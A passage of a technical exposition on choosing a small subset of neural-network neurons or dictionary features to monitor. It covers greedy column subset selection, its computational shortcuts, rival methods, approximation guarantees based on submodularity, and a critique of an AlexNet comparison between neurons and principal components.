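| Multiplications to choose 20, keeping running totals | 0.3 billion | 5 billion |

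These figures assume four bytes per number and leave out the work of computing the covariances. That work is much larger for neurons, at about 17 trillion multiplications for a million tokens, or half that if the program uses the table's symmetry.

The last row of the table relies on a trick from both of the Farahat papers. The program never updates G or H. It keeps only the top and bottom of each candidate's score, fⱼ = Σᵢ Hᵢⱼ² and gⱼ = Gⱼⱼ. After choosing p, it computes wⱼ = Gⱼₚ/√Gₚₚ for every feature and vᵢ = Hᵢₚ/√Gₚₚ for every neuron, then adjusts the totals:

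fⱼ ← fⱼ − 2wⱼ Σᵢ vᵢHᵢⱼ + wⱼ² Σᵢ vᵢ²

gⱼ ← gⱼ − wⱼ²

The program can compute the residual values it needs from the original covariances and the v and w stored from earlier steps. So it must hold the original H, but it uses only one column of G per step.

Computing that column takes little compute for SAE features, because most entries of the feature table are zero. If 80 features fire on each token, an average feature in a dictionary of 65,000 fires on about 1,200 tokens in a million. Computing its covariances with all the other features then takes about 100,000 multiplications. Subtracting the means first would fill in the zeros, so the program should average the products of the raw values and then subtract the product of the means.

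### Shortcuts for larger pools

One layer and one dictionary fit on an ordinary server without approximation. Thirty layers would be harder to fit because their dictionaries would have about two million features in total. G would then take 15 terabytes, and H would take nearly a terabyte if the target included all the neurons in those layers.

Random projection shrinks the target by replacing the neurons with a smaller number of random weighted sums of them. The program then chooses features that reconstruct these sums. Reconstruction errors stay roughly the same because random sums approximately preserve distances. Altschuler and colleagues cite a result that on the order of k/ε² sums are enough to estimate the variance retained to within a fraction ε. With k = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is around 2,000 sums, which is a small reduction for a layer of 4,096 neurons but a large one for thirty layers.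 Farahat and colleagues used only 100 sums in their largest experiments, and that number would bring H for the thirty layers below one gigabyte.

A program can also score only a random sample of the candidates at each step. Altschuler and colleagues sample (m/k) × ln(1/δ) of the m candidates, where a smaller δ means a larger sample and a smaller expected loss. With 65,000 features, k = 20 and δ = 0.1, that is about 7,500 per step. Any particular feature then has a 9% chance of never being scored, so the program can miss an important one. Sampling also saves only a modest amount of time when running totals already make scores quick to compute, because the program must apply all the subtractions a feature missed before scoring it again. Sampling is more useful when each score is slow to compute, for example when it requires running the network.

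To split the work over several machines, each machine runs greedy selection on its own share of the candidates, and one machine then runs it again on the features they selected. With eight machines, each would handle 8,125 features and a G of 66 million entries. Farahat and colleagues warn against having each machine reconstruct only its own columns, because a column can summarise the others on its machine well but be irrelevant to the rest of the data. All the machines should try to reconstruct the same target, which random projection makes small enough to send to each of them.

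The candidates should also be split among the machines at random. Altschuler and colleagues construct a case where each machine's candidates can cover one block of the target that every other machine's candidates can also cover, and a second block that no other machine's can. The two blocks can't be told apart using one machine's candidates alone, so the finalists cover the shared block repeatedly and leave out most of the private ones. Assigning each layer's dictionary to its own machine might cause a similar problem, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

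### Rival methods

Pivoted QR, a standard routine in numerical software, also picks columns one at a time and subtracts what they explain. But it picks the column with the largest residual variance Rⱼⱼ and ignores how well that column predicts the others. If one isolated neuron has variance 9 and ten near-copies have variance 8 each, pivoted QR picks the isolated neuron, while greedy selection picks a copy and recovers almost 80 units of variance. Farahat and colleagues found greedy selection clearly more accurate than pivoted QR on three sets of images. They left pivoted QR out of the plots for three document collections because it was too slow. Strong rank-revealing QR, a more elaborate version, did about as well as plain pivoted QR.

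A program computes leverage scores once, from the leading PCs, so a neuron's score doesn't fall when the program chooses a near-copy of it. Methods based on them usually draw more columns than they need, at random with probabilities based on the scores, and then prune the draw with QR or greedy selection. Farahat and colleagues compared this with greedy selection on 193,844 news documents, choosing whole documents as the columns. On their accuracy scale, 0 is as good as a random choice and 100 is as good as the same number of PCs:

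| Method | Minutes to choose 10 | Accuracy, 10 columns | 100 columns | 500 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage sampling, then greedy | 1.3 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 18.4 |
| Greedy, target from the leading PCs | 16.6 | 41.5 | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| Greedy, target of 100 Gaussian sums | 5.8 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 67.8 |
| Greedy, target of 100 sparse ±1 sums | 2.2 | 40.3 | 62.4 | 67.9 |

Leverage sampling does badly here partly because it draws only a few dozen documents when the goal is to select ten, which leaves greedy selection little to choose from. The two kinds of random sum perform alike at 100 and 500 columns but differ by 11 points at ten, which is closer to the size of a dashboard. The table has no error bars, so the gap may be due to chance. When random projection is used to choose a small set, repeating the run with new random sums would show whether the choice holds. On a million small images,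 the target from the leading PCs gave slightly better accuracy than random sums but took about three times as long.

Altschuler and colleagues found a much smaller difference between leverage sampling and greedy selection. On handwritten digits, with pixels as columns, both methods came within 1% of PCA's reconstruction once they had selected 300 of the 784 pixels. That is a large share of the pixels, so we can infer little from it about choosing 20 neurons from 4,096. On a text collection with 100,000 columns, the researchers trained a classifier on the selected columns. With 500 columns, accuracy was 85.8% for PCA, 81.8% for leverage sampling, 80.2% for distributed greedy selection and 54.9% for random choice. Greedy selection was 72 times faster than leverage sampling, which had to compute the leading PCs exactly, but only 2.4 times faster with 2,500 columns.

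The k + 1 guarantee comes from determinantal (or volume) sampling, which draws the set at random. In the three-neuron layer, it would draw the best pair 44% of the time and retain 87.7% of the variance on average, slightly more than greedy selection's 85.4%. Farahat and colleagues call the deterministic versions infeasible for large data sets and did not test them. Random draws can give a different dashboard each time, so a user would want to draw several sets and keep the best.

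The group lasso instead replaces the search with a smooth optimisation problem that penalises every variable it uses. On the BlackRock data it did notably worse than the best of 25 random subsets. Sood and Hastie found that it kept adding variables highly correlated with ones it had already selected.

None of these comparisons used a neural network's activations. Greedy selection fairly clearly outperformed pivoted QR and the group lasso, but its advantage over leverage sampling seems to depend on the data.

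### Too few tokens

Greedy selection fits the noise in its data as well as the signal. Ordozgoiti, Mozo and García López de Lacalle (2018) point out in *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* that ordinary regression doesn't limit the size of its weights. With few rows, a subset can look excellent because huge weights happen to cancel the noise in that sample. Their version chooses columns with a penalty λ on the squared weights, as in ridge regression.

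With the penalty, the chosen columns no longer reconstruct even themselves perfectly. A monitor displays those columns directly, so errors in reconstructing them don't matter. Ordozgoiti and colleagues therefore count only the errors on the other columns, and they give a small example in which this changes which column is chosen next.

They tested the method on six data sets by selecting 16 to 512 columns using 1% to 16% of the training rows, then measuring the error on separate test rows. For a fair comparison, they also used penalised weights to evaluate the choices made by plain greedy selection. The regularised choices did better, especially with few rows and many columns, though the improvement was moderate on the handwritten digits and a collection of news statistics. When they repeatedly added slight noise to 100 rows of data, the regularised method also chose more consistent subsets.

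For 20 neurons and a million tokens, the penalty will probably change little. It matters more for dictionary features, because a feature that fires on only 30 of those million tokens gives the regression only 30 examples to learn from. A simple precaution is to exclude features that fire on fewer than some minimum number of tokens, but this also excludes features for rare events, which may be what the monitor is meant to detect.

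### Preparing the data

Subtracting the means can change which neuron is selected first. In the four-neuron toy matrix, neuron A retains 13 of 16 units of variance and B retains 12.4, so A is selected first. If the program skips the centring and works with raw squared values, the total is 36, B recovers 31.9 and A recovers 31.5, so B is selected first. The shares also rise from about 80% to 88%, because much of what the chosen neuron now "explains" is the other neurons' constant averages. This doesn't help with monitoring, since the averages can be written down in advance.

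Scaling the neurons to equal variance can also change which candidate is selected, as it did in the toy matrix. In some language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values and would dominate the selection without scaling. With scaling, the method may use some of its twenty readings to reconstruct noise in neurons whose activations barely vary. When the candidates are dictionary features, the choice of whether to scale applies only to the target neurons.

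Near-duplicate neurons raise each other's scores when neurons are both the candidates and the target. A signal that appears in ten neurons counts ten times, so ten copies of variance 1 rank above a single neuron of variance 9. Duplicate features in a dictionary don't raise each other's scores, because the score is summed over neurons. With either kind of candidate, once the program has chosen one copy, the others add almost nothing. Which copy it chooses may depend on tiny differences between samples of text, so two runs can produce different lists that carry nearly the same information. The residual variance of a near-copy is also close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies rounding errors, so the program should skip any candidate whose residual variance has fallen to a tiny fraction of its original value.

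The variance retained on the tokens used for selection overestimates the variance retained on new text, so the final figure should come from held-out text. Splitting by document is safer than splitting by token, because tokens from the same document resemble one another. The weights and means should come from the selection data and stay fixed. Testing then takes only one more covariance table, computed on the held-out text around those same means.

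### When to stop

The highest score at each step is the variance that the selected candidate adds, so a single run gives the curve of variance retained against subset size without extra computation. Selection can stop when the subset retains a target share of the variance, or when the curve flattens.

Retained variance can still rise sharply after a flat stretch. Suppose the target is a signal with variance 1, one feature carries the signal plus noise of variance 9, and another carries only the noise. The first feature alone retains 10% of the target's variance and the second alone retains none, but together they retain all of it, because the regression subtracts the noise. A rule that stopped after the first feature because it retained only 10% would miss the other 90%. Running the selection ten or twenty steps past the intended size takes little compute and shows whether such a jump occurs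 within those steps.

More formal rules exist, but they suit small data sets better. Sood and Hastie use a hypothesis test to pick the size, and on a 44-question personality survey it suggested cutting more than half of the questions. The test relies on their model of a true subset that generates the other variables, which a trained layer is unlikely to fit. With millions of tokens, it would probably reject every subset small enough to watch. Ordozgoiti and colleagues suggest stopping when the error approaches a lower bound:

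λ² Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ (σᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ))²

Here σᵢ² is the variance of the i-th PC times the number of rows, if the columns are centred, and the sum runs over the PCs after the first k. The bound is necessary because the penalty keeps the error above zero. But with a million tokens and λ = 1, nearly every σᵢ² is very large, so the bound is close to zero and isn't useful. For a dashboard, the number of readings a person can follow will usually limit how many features to select before the bound does.

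## What the guarantees for greedy selection promise

In the three-neuron layer, greedy selection retained 2.56 units of variance, while the best pair retained 2.72. With twenty features chosen from thousands, nobody can compute the best subset to see how much greedy selection missed, but a theorem can bound the loss without it. The best-known theorem guarantees about 63% of the best possible value, but it requires a property that variance retained doesn't have. The versions that do apply to variance retained usually guarantee much less.

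### The 63% result

The classical theorem is about submodular objectives, in which a candidate never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Ipsen and Saibaba (2026), in *Revisiting column subset selection through the lens of submodularity*, write the condition as

f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) whenever S is inside T and x is outside both

Coverage is a standard example. Let f(S) be the number of tokens on which at least one feature in S fires. Adding a new feature raises f by the number of tokens on which it fires and no feature in S does, and that number never increases as S grows.

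The theorem also assumes that f is zero for the empty set and never falls when the set grows. OPT is the value of the best k-subset, and the gap is the difference between OPT and the value of the current greedy set. Adding all k members of the best subset would close the gap. Because f is submodular, their separate gains add up to at least this joint gain, so at least one member would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Greedy selection picks a candidate that closes at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT. For k = 20 that is 36%, so greedy selection reaches at least 64% of OPT. For large k the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

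Variance retained happens to be submodular in the three-neuron layer. The theorem therefore guarantees at least 75% of the best value for k = 2, and greedy selection got 94%.

A similar theorem, restated by Ipsen and Saibaba, gives swapping a lower guarantee than greedy selection. A set that no single swap can improve has at least k/(2k − 1) of the best value, which is 51% for k = 20. Sood and Hastie nevertheless found that swapping did better than greedy selection in practice, so comparing the worst-case guarantees is little help in choosing a method. Swapping can also start from the greedy selection, and because it never lowers the value, the result keeps the 64% guarantee.

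### Why variance retained is not submodular

Suppose each column is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated signals with variance 1, written as its pair of weights. The target is the second signal, (0, 1), and the candidates are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The first candidate is uncorrelated with the target and explains none of its variance. The second explains 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Together they explain 100%, because subtracting the first from the second leaves a tenth of the target. So (1, 0) adds nothing to the empty set but adds about 99 percentage points to a set that already contains (1, 0.1).

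Statisticians use the term suppressor for a variable that, like (1, 0), helps only by cancelling part of another variable. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, cite their earlier result that the variance explained is submodular if the candidates contain no suppressors, even after conditioning on other candidates.

The failure can also occur when neurons are both the candidates and the target. Suppose a layer consists of (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and ten copies of (0, 1), with a total variance of 12.01. Neuron (1, 0) alone retains 2 units of variance, but adding it to (1, 0.1) raises the variance retained from 2.1 to 12.01. Greedy selection still does well here because it first picks a copy of (0, 1), which retains 10.01 units, and then completes the reconstruction with either (1, 0) or (1, 0.1). In ordinary column subset selection, every target column is also a candidate, so it can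 always be selected directly instead of being reconstructed from a suppressor pair. A dictionary may not contain such a candidate.

### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe measure how far an objective is from being submodular with the submodularity ratio γ:

γ = min [ Σ_{x∈S} ( f(L ∪ {x}) − f(L) ) ] / [ f(L ∪ S) − f(L) ]

The minimum runs over every subset L of the greedy selection and every set S of up to k other candidates. The numerator is the sum of the gains from adding each member of S to L separately, and the denominator is the gain from adding them all together. In the suppressor example, with L empty and both candidates in S, the separate gains add up to about 0.01 and the joint gain is 1, so the ratio is about 0.01. An objective is submodular exactly when γ is at least 1 for every starting set and every k.

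The proof of the 63% result needs only one change. The separate gains now add up to at least γ times the joint gain, so each step closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k. After k steps, greedy selection has at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value:

| γ | Guaranteed share of the best subset's value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% |

Das and Kempe prove this for a single target variable, such as a label. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026) states the argument for any objective that never decreases as the set grows, so it also applies to the variance retained across a whole layer.

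One bad combination of candidates can make γ small for the whole run. *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) therefore lets γ change from step to step. Suppose γ is 0.1 for the first ten of twenty steps and 1 for the last ten. Combining the steps guarantees 43% of the best value, compared with 9.5% if γ is 0.1 throughout.

The same proof applies when a person sometimes skips the top-scoring feature because its label is useless. *Column and row subset selection using nuclear scores* (2024) calls a selection approximately greedy if each added feature achieves at least 1/(1 + ζ) of the highest available gain. Each step then closes at least γ/(k(1 + ζ)) of the gap. If every chosen feature has at least 80% of the top score, then ζ = 0.25, and for γ = 1 the guarantee falls modestly, from 63% to 55%.

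### How correlations among candidates affect γ

Computing γ directly would mean searching through all sets of up to k candidates. Das and Kempe instead prove that γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue found in any correlation matrix of 2k candidates. This eigenvalue is the lowest variance that a weighted sum of the candidates can have when each candidate is scaled to variance 1 and the squared weights add up to 1. It is 1 if the candidates are uncorrelated and 0 if one is an exact weighted sum of the others. For two candidates with positive correlation ρ, it is 1 − ρ.

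The link comes from the regression formula. Regressing each candidate in S on L leaves a residual. If b lists the residuals' correlations with the target and C is the residuals' correlation matrix, the separate gains add up to bᵀb and the joint gain is bᵀC⁻¹b. The joint gain is at most bᵀb divided by C's smallest eigenvalue, so the ratio of separate to joint gains is at least that eigenvalue. Das and Kempe also show that C's smallest eigenvalue is no lower than that of the correlation matrix for L and S together. The bound holds for each neuron, so it also holds for the layer's total.

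If every pair of candidates has correlation 0.25, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.75 and greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 53% of the best value. But a single pair with correlation 0.99 lowers the eigenvalue to 0.01 or less, which reduces the guarantee to about 1% at most. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features could easily contain such a pair.

The eigenvalue is often far below the ratio when features are near-copies. Suppose two features with correlation 0.99 each have correlation 0.7 with the target. Each explains 49% of its variance alone, and together they still explain only 49%, so the ratio for this pair is about 2. The ratio approaches the eigenvalue only when the target depends on the small difference between the two features, as it does in the suppressor example. In Das and Kempe's experiments, the covariance matrices were close to singular, which makes the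 eigenvalue bound nearly useless, but γ was significantly larger.

Their analysis also covers two simpler selection rules:

| Rule | Guarantee if every pair of candidates has correlation 0.25, k = 20 |
|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 53% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 43% |
| The 20 individually best candidates | 13% |

Orthogonal matching pursuit works like greedy selection but doesn't divide by each candidate's residual variance. The last rule ranks candidates by how well each one predicts the target on its own, so it may choose twenty that carry the same information. Its guarantee is the smallest eigenvalue divided by the largest, which is 5.75 here. If the twenty candidates were near-copies of each other, the largest eigenvalue would approach 20.

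### A guarantee that depends only on the best subset

Altschuler and colleagues avoid the problem of near-copies elsewhere in the pool, but their guarantee requires choosing many more than k columns. They prove that greedy selection retains at least 1 − ε of the variance retained by the best k columns once it has chosen

16k / (εσ)

columns. Here σ is the smallest squared singular value of the best subset after scaling its columns to length 1. For centred columns, this is the smallest eigenvalue of the best subset's correlation matrix. Earlier analyses used the lowest such value over all sets of k columns, so one pair of near-copies anywhere could ruin the bound. The best subset usually has no reason to include two near-copies, so its σ can be much larger. The exception is a suppressor pair, where the small difference between two columns is exactly what the reconstruction needs.

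The proof starts with a single target column u, the columns T chosen so far, and the best subset S. We write f(S) for the part of u's squared length that S recovers, and assume that S recovers more than T.

1. Find the weighted sum of S's columns, scaled to length 1, that points most nearly towards u. Call it x = Σ αᵢvᵢ. By the definition of σ, its squared weights add up to at most 1/σ.
2. Remove the part of x that T can already reproduce, and call the rest x′. The inner product of x′ and u is at least √f(S) − √f(T), which is at least (f(S) − f(T)) / (2√f(S)).
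3. Each vᵢ also has a part that T cannot reproduce, and x′ is the sum of those parts with the same weights αᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared inner product of x′ and u is at most Σαᵢ² times the sum of the separate gains from adding each vᵢ to T. The separate gains therefore add up to at least σ(f(S) − f(T))² / (4f(S)).

Adding this up over all the target columns, with Jensen's inequality to combine the squares, gives a bound of the same form for the whole layer. Since S has k columns, at least one of them has

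gain ≥ σ × gap² / (4k × OPT)

where the gap is OPT minus the variance retained so far. For a submodular objective the corresponding gain is gap/k. The square makes a large difference late in the run. When the gap has fallen to a tenth of OPT, the guaranteed gain is a hundredth of what it was at the start, whereas in the submodular case it would be a tenth.

The last part of the proof bounds the number of columns selected. Halving a gap of size Δ takes at most 8k × OPT/(σΔ) columns, so the bound doubles with each halving. Reducing the gap to at most ε × OPT therefore takes fewer than 16k/(εσ) columns in total.

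With k = 20, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives 6,400 columns. A Gemma-2-2B layer has about 2,300 neurons, and choosing all of them retains 100% of the variance, so the theorem's guarantee is not useful there. Even if the best twenty neurons were completely uncorrelated, the formula would still give 3,200. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, 6,400 is 9% of the pool, but it is 320 times as many as a person can follow.

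Some of this excess comes from counting by halvings. If the guaranteed gain is applied one column at a time instead, the gap after r columns is at most OPT/(1 + σr/(4k)). By that count, 1,440 columns are enough to retain 90% of what the best twenty retain. For twenty columns, the guarantee is 11% of the best value.

Altschuler and colleagues also extend the theorem to two of the shortcuts for large pools. If each step scores only a random sample of the candidates, the guarantee drops from 1 − ε to 1 − ε − δ on average, with the same number of columns. A larger sample makes δ smaller.

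Splitting the candidates at random among several machines weakens the guarantee much more. Each machine chooses 32k/σ columns and the final round chooses 12k/σ, or 1,280 and 480 when k = 20 and σ = 0.5. The expected value is at least OPT/(8κ), where κ is the largest eigenvalue of the best subset's correlation matrix divided by the smallest. If κ is 4, that is about 3% of the best value. Repeating the procedure for a number of rounds proportional to κ/ε restores the 1 − ε guarantee. On the handwritten digits, however, a single round did almost as well as ordinary greedy selection, except at the smallest subset sizes.

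### A pool that misleads greedy selection

Altschuler and colleagues construct a pool on which greedy selection does need a number of columns proportional to 1/(εσ). The pool contains the suppressor pair (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which together reconstruct the target exactly, and many decoys. Each decoy is 0.2 times the target plus its own independent noise of variance 1.

A decoy alone explains 3.8% of the target, while (1, 0.1) explains 1% and (1, 0) explains nothing. Greedy selection therefore picks a decoy. At the next step another decoy again has the highest score, and this continues until the decoys run out. Averaging many decoys gradually cancels their noise:

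| Decoys chosen | Share of the target explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 225 | 90% |
| 2,475 | 99% |

The best pair explains 100%. If greedy selection picks two decoys, swapping one feature at a time doesn't lead to the best pair, because replacing just one decoy with either member of the pair lowers the share explained. Both decoys have to be replaced at once. Backward elimination would find the pair, since dropping a decoy doesn't lower the share explained while both members remain in the set.

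If the weight in the pair is changed from 0.1, and each decoy puts twice the new weight on the target, the number of columns needed grows in proportion to 1/σ. The theorem therefore has the right dependence on ε and σ, but its constant is far from exact. In this example, its upper bound for reaching 90% is about 64,000 columns, while greedy selection needs 225.

### Limits that apply to every fast algorithm

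There is also a limit to how much a better algorithm can improve the guarantee. Altschuler and colleagues note that choosing exactly k columns from a separate pool is at least as hard as maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many items as possible. According to *Weakly Submodular Functions* (2014), Feige proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best coverage unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So there is probably no fast method that always finds twenty dictionary features with, say, 90% of the best value.

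For objectives with γ below 1, *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − e^(−γ) for every such objective. *On Maximization of Weakly Modular Functions* (2018) has a similar result for a related class. The 2019 proof assumes that the algorithm can get information about the objective only by evaluating it on individual sets. A feature-selection program also has the covariances, which contain more information. The proof therefore does not rule out an algorithm that uses the covariances to guarantee more than 1 − e^(−γ) for variance retained, up to the 63% limit from coverage.

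These are worst-case limits, and greedy selection can find the best subset exactly when the data are favourable. *Progressive Stochastic Greedy Sparse Reconstruction and Support Selection* (Hashemi, Vikalo and de Veciana, 2019) discusses the case where the candidates are columns of independent random noise and the target is an exact weighted sum of k of them. With enough rows, orthogonal matching pursuit identifies those k columns with high probability. Features in a trained network are correlated, and no set of twenty is likely to reconstruct a layer exactly, so this result gives little reason to expect greedy selection to find the best features to monitor.

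### Guarantees from leverage scores

The number σ depends on the best subset, which nobody knows, so a user can't work out how many columns the 2016 theorem requires. Guarantees based on leverage scores use quantities that a program can compute.

Belhadji and colleagues describe a rule from Papailiopoulos, Kyrillidis and Boutsidis for selecting neurons. It ranks the neurons by leverage score, which measures how heavily the first k PCs weight each one. The scores of all the neurons add up to k, and the rule takes neurons from the top until their scores add up to more than k − ε. The unsquared reconstruction error is then at most 1/(1 − ε) times that of k PCs. With ε = 0.5, the selected neurons lose at most four times as much variance as k PCs do.

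A program can count how many neurons the rule selects before anyone uses the method. For k = 20 and ε = 0.5, the selected neurons' scores must add up to at least 19.5. About twenty neurons are enough if twenty have scores close to 1, but the rule selects more than 2,240 of the 2,300 neurons if all their scores are equal.

Papailiopoulos and colleagues also prove that the rule can need relatively few columns if the i-th largest score is proportional to 1/i^(1+η) for some positive η. The scores for twenty PCs in a layer of 2,300 neurons can't follow this pattern, because they have to add up to 20. No score can exceed 1, so scores that followed it would add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,300, which is about 8.3. For the rule to need few columns here, the scores would have to stay high for about the first twenty neurons and then fall quickly.

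Dictionary features need a different guarantee, because the leading PCs of the dictionary's activations may have little to do with the neurons to be reconstructed. In *Generalized Leverage Scores* (Ordozgoiti, Matakos and Gionis, 2022), the program can choose any set of PCs of the pool that accounts for enough of the target, and then takes the features with the highest leverage scores on those PCs. These features retain at least (1 − ε)² of the target's total variance, which is 81% for ε = 0.1. The 2016 theorem guarantees only a share of the variance that the best k columns retain.

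Skipping over high-variance PCs weakens the result. Suppose the method uses 20 PCs and the selected features' scores on them add up to s. Let w be the variance of the largest PC it skipped divided by the variance of the smallest PC it used. The alignment between the selected features and the 20 PCs, on a scale from 0 to 20, is at least

s − w(20 − s)

With s = 19.5, the bound is 19 for w = 1 and 14.5 for w = 10. At w = 40 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The number of features also depends on how quickly the leverage scores fall. If the leverage is spread over thousands of features, the method must select thousands, so its advantage over the 2016 theorem is that the user knows this in advance.

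Random sampling by leverage score has weaker guarantees. The first such theorem that Belhadji and colleagues cite requires 4,000k²/ε² × ln(1/δ) columns, which is about 370 million for k = 20, ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure. They also cite a more elaborate algorithm, by Boutsidis, Drineas and Magdon-Ismail, that needs about 2k/ε columns, or 400, to come within 10%, on average, of the squared error of twenty PCs. So for neurons, methods other than plain greedy selection have the best guarantees.

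### Newer bounds

Work from 2026 improves the theory of greedy selection, but mostly by changing the objective or the algorithm. Ipsen and Saibaba study the volume of the box spanned by the chosen columns. They show that the logarithm of this volume is submodular and that pivoted QR is the greedy algorithm for maximizing it. Pivoted QR therefore reaches at least 63% of the best log-volume if the columns are independent and the matrix's singular values are large enough.

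A high log-volume doesn't ensure a good reconstruction, because the volume doesn't measure how well the chosen columns predict the other neurons. The percentage also depends on the units. Multiplying every activation by 10 adds the same amount to the log-volume of every k-subset, which moves the ratio of two subsets' log-volumes closer to 1 even though the subsets are the same.

*Computing Strong Rank-Revealing Factorizations for Matrices with Orthonormal Rows* (2026) gives a deterministic method that computes the leading PCs and uses them to select exactly k neurons. When the variance beyond the first k PCs is spread evenly over the remaining directions, the method's squared error is at most k + 1 times that of the PCs, which matches the best possible worst-case factor.

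*Incremental Column Subset Selection via Conditional Determinantal Point Processes* (Grigori and Xue, 2026) presents a method suited to a dashboard that grows over time. The method selects columns in several stages, and each new draw depends on the columns already selected. The paper proves bounds on the expected reconstruction error, and in the experiments the staged method was about as accurate as selecting all the columns at once.

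Some users will want quotas, such as at most two features from each layer. Greedy selection can respect a quota by skipping candidates that would break it, but the usual proof no longer works. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* cites a guarantee of (1 + 1/γ)⁻² for a randomised version under such quotas. This guarantees 25% for γ = 1 and 11% for γ = 0.5, compared with 63% and 39% without quotas.

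Changing the objective slightly can also remove the guarantee. *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* (2026) considers the norm of the selected columns' pseudoinverse, which is large when those columns are nearly redundant and the regression weights are unstable. The paper gives an example where greedily adding columns "fails catastrophically" for this norm, and proposes running the selection on an orthonormal version of the matrix instead.

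### Where the guarantees stop

The theorems about greedy selection guarantee a fraction of what the best subset of the pool retains, not of what principal components retain. If the best twenty features in a dictionary retain only 10% of a layer's variance, a greedy selection that retains 6.3% would satisfy even the 63% guarantee.

The guarantees also put only a weak limit on the variance lost. If the best twenty neurons retain 98% of the variance, a selection with 63% of that value retains 62% and loses 19 times as much as the best subset. Even a 90% guarantee would allow it to lose almost six times as much. In the decoy example, the best pair loses nothing, but greedy selection loses some variance until it has selected all the decoys, so there is no general limit on the ratio of greedy selection's loss to the best subset's.

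The guarantees apply to the value of a set, so greedy selection may still choose a different set on new text, such as one with a different copy of a duplicated feature. Sampling the candidates makes this inconsistency worse. Hashemi and colleagues prove that if each step scores only a fixed fraction of the pool, the probability of finding exactly the right set stays below 0.63 as the problem grows, even in their favourable setting of random candidates. Their own method therefore scores more candidates with each successive step. With 65,000 candidates, k = 20 and their error parameter at 0.1, it would score about 7,500 candidates for the first pick and the whole pool for the last two.

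The theorems also apply only to the activation matrix used in the selection, so they don't rule out overfitting when that matrix has too few rows.

The proofs don't use the features' labels, so the guarantees have the same form for a pool of random directions as for a dictionary of carefully labelled features. The theorems still apply if someone first discards the badly labelled features, but the guarantees are then relative to the best subset of the remaining features, which may be much worse than the best subset of the full dictionary.

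Once a selection exists, a simpler check than these theorems is to divide the variance it retains by the variance the same number of PCs retain. No k readings can retain more variance than k PCs on the same data, so this ratio is a lower limit on the selection's share of the variance the best subset would retain. In the three-neuron layer, greedy selection retains 85.4% and the PCs retain 95.0%, so greedy selection has at least about 90% of the best pair's value, a bound that doesn't require searching for that pair. The true figure is 94%. If twenty selected features retain 30% and twenty PCs retain 60%, the selection has at least half of the best value, but the ratio alone doesn't establish whether a better selection exists or the pool itself is poor.

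## Neurons against principal components in experiments

A program can directly measure how far neurons fall short of PCs in any particular layer. Dey and colleagues compared the two on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and concluded that PCs describe a layer more completely than neurons do and are easier for people to interpret. They advise against using neurons as a basis for explaining "networks like AlexNet". Their evidence on variance is much weaker than it looks, because their measure credits correlations between neurons to the PCs but not to the neurons.

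### The AlexNet comparison

Dey's 2021 thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, already contains the comparison made in the 2025 paper. The researchers ran ImageNet photographs through the trained network and kept one activation vector per photograph for each layer, recorded before the layer's nonlinear function. In a fully connected layer, this vector has one entry per neuron. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, it has one entry per filter, taken at a single position.

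They then ranked the PCs and neurons separately by variance and counted how many of each it takes to account for a given share of the total. In fc1, the first fully connected layer, it takes the top 42 PCs or the top 2,782 neurons to account for 80% of the variance. The layer has 4,096 neurons, so this is about 1% of the PCs compared with 68% of the neurons.

### What the count of 2,782 neurons measures

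The count of 2,782 comes from adding up each neuron's own variance, so it doesn't account for how well correlated neurons predict one another. A single principal component, however, can capture the variance that many neurons share.

An artificial layer shows how far this can mislead. Suppose 100 neurons each have variance 1 and every pair has the same correlation. These are the numbers needed to reach 80% of the variance:

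| Correlation between any two neurons | Neurons, counting own variance | Neurons, with regression | PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a single neuron retains 81.2% of the variance when a regression uses it to predict the other neurons, compared with 90.1% for the first PC. Counting only a neuron's own variance makes neurons look 80 times less efficient than PCs. The example favors neurons, because every neuron predicts all the others equally well.

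If all the neurons in fc1 had equal variance, it would take 3,277 of them to reach 80% of the layer's variance, counting only their own. The actual count of 2,782 is not far below that, so it mainly shows that the variance is spread fairly evenly over the layer. It doesn't show how many neurons are needed to predict the rest.

The published figures put that number between 42 and 2,782. It can't be lower because no set of readings retains more variance than the same number of PCs, and it can't be higher because regression on a set of neurons retains at least those neurons' own variance. For lower targets, the theorem on choosing more columns than PCs gives a much tighter upper limit. Since 42 PCs leave at most 20% of the variance unexplained, some set of 83 neurons leaves at most twice that, and so retains at least 60%. Some set of 209 neurons retains at least 75%. These are worst-case guarantees,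 and well-chosen neurons in a real layer may do considerably better.

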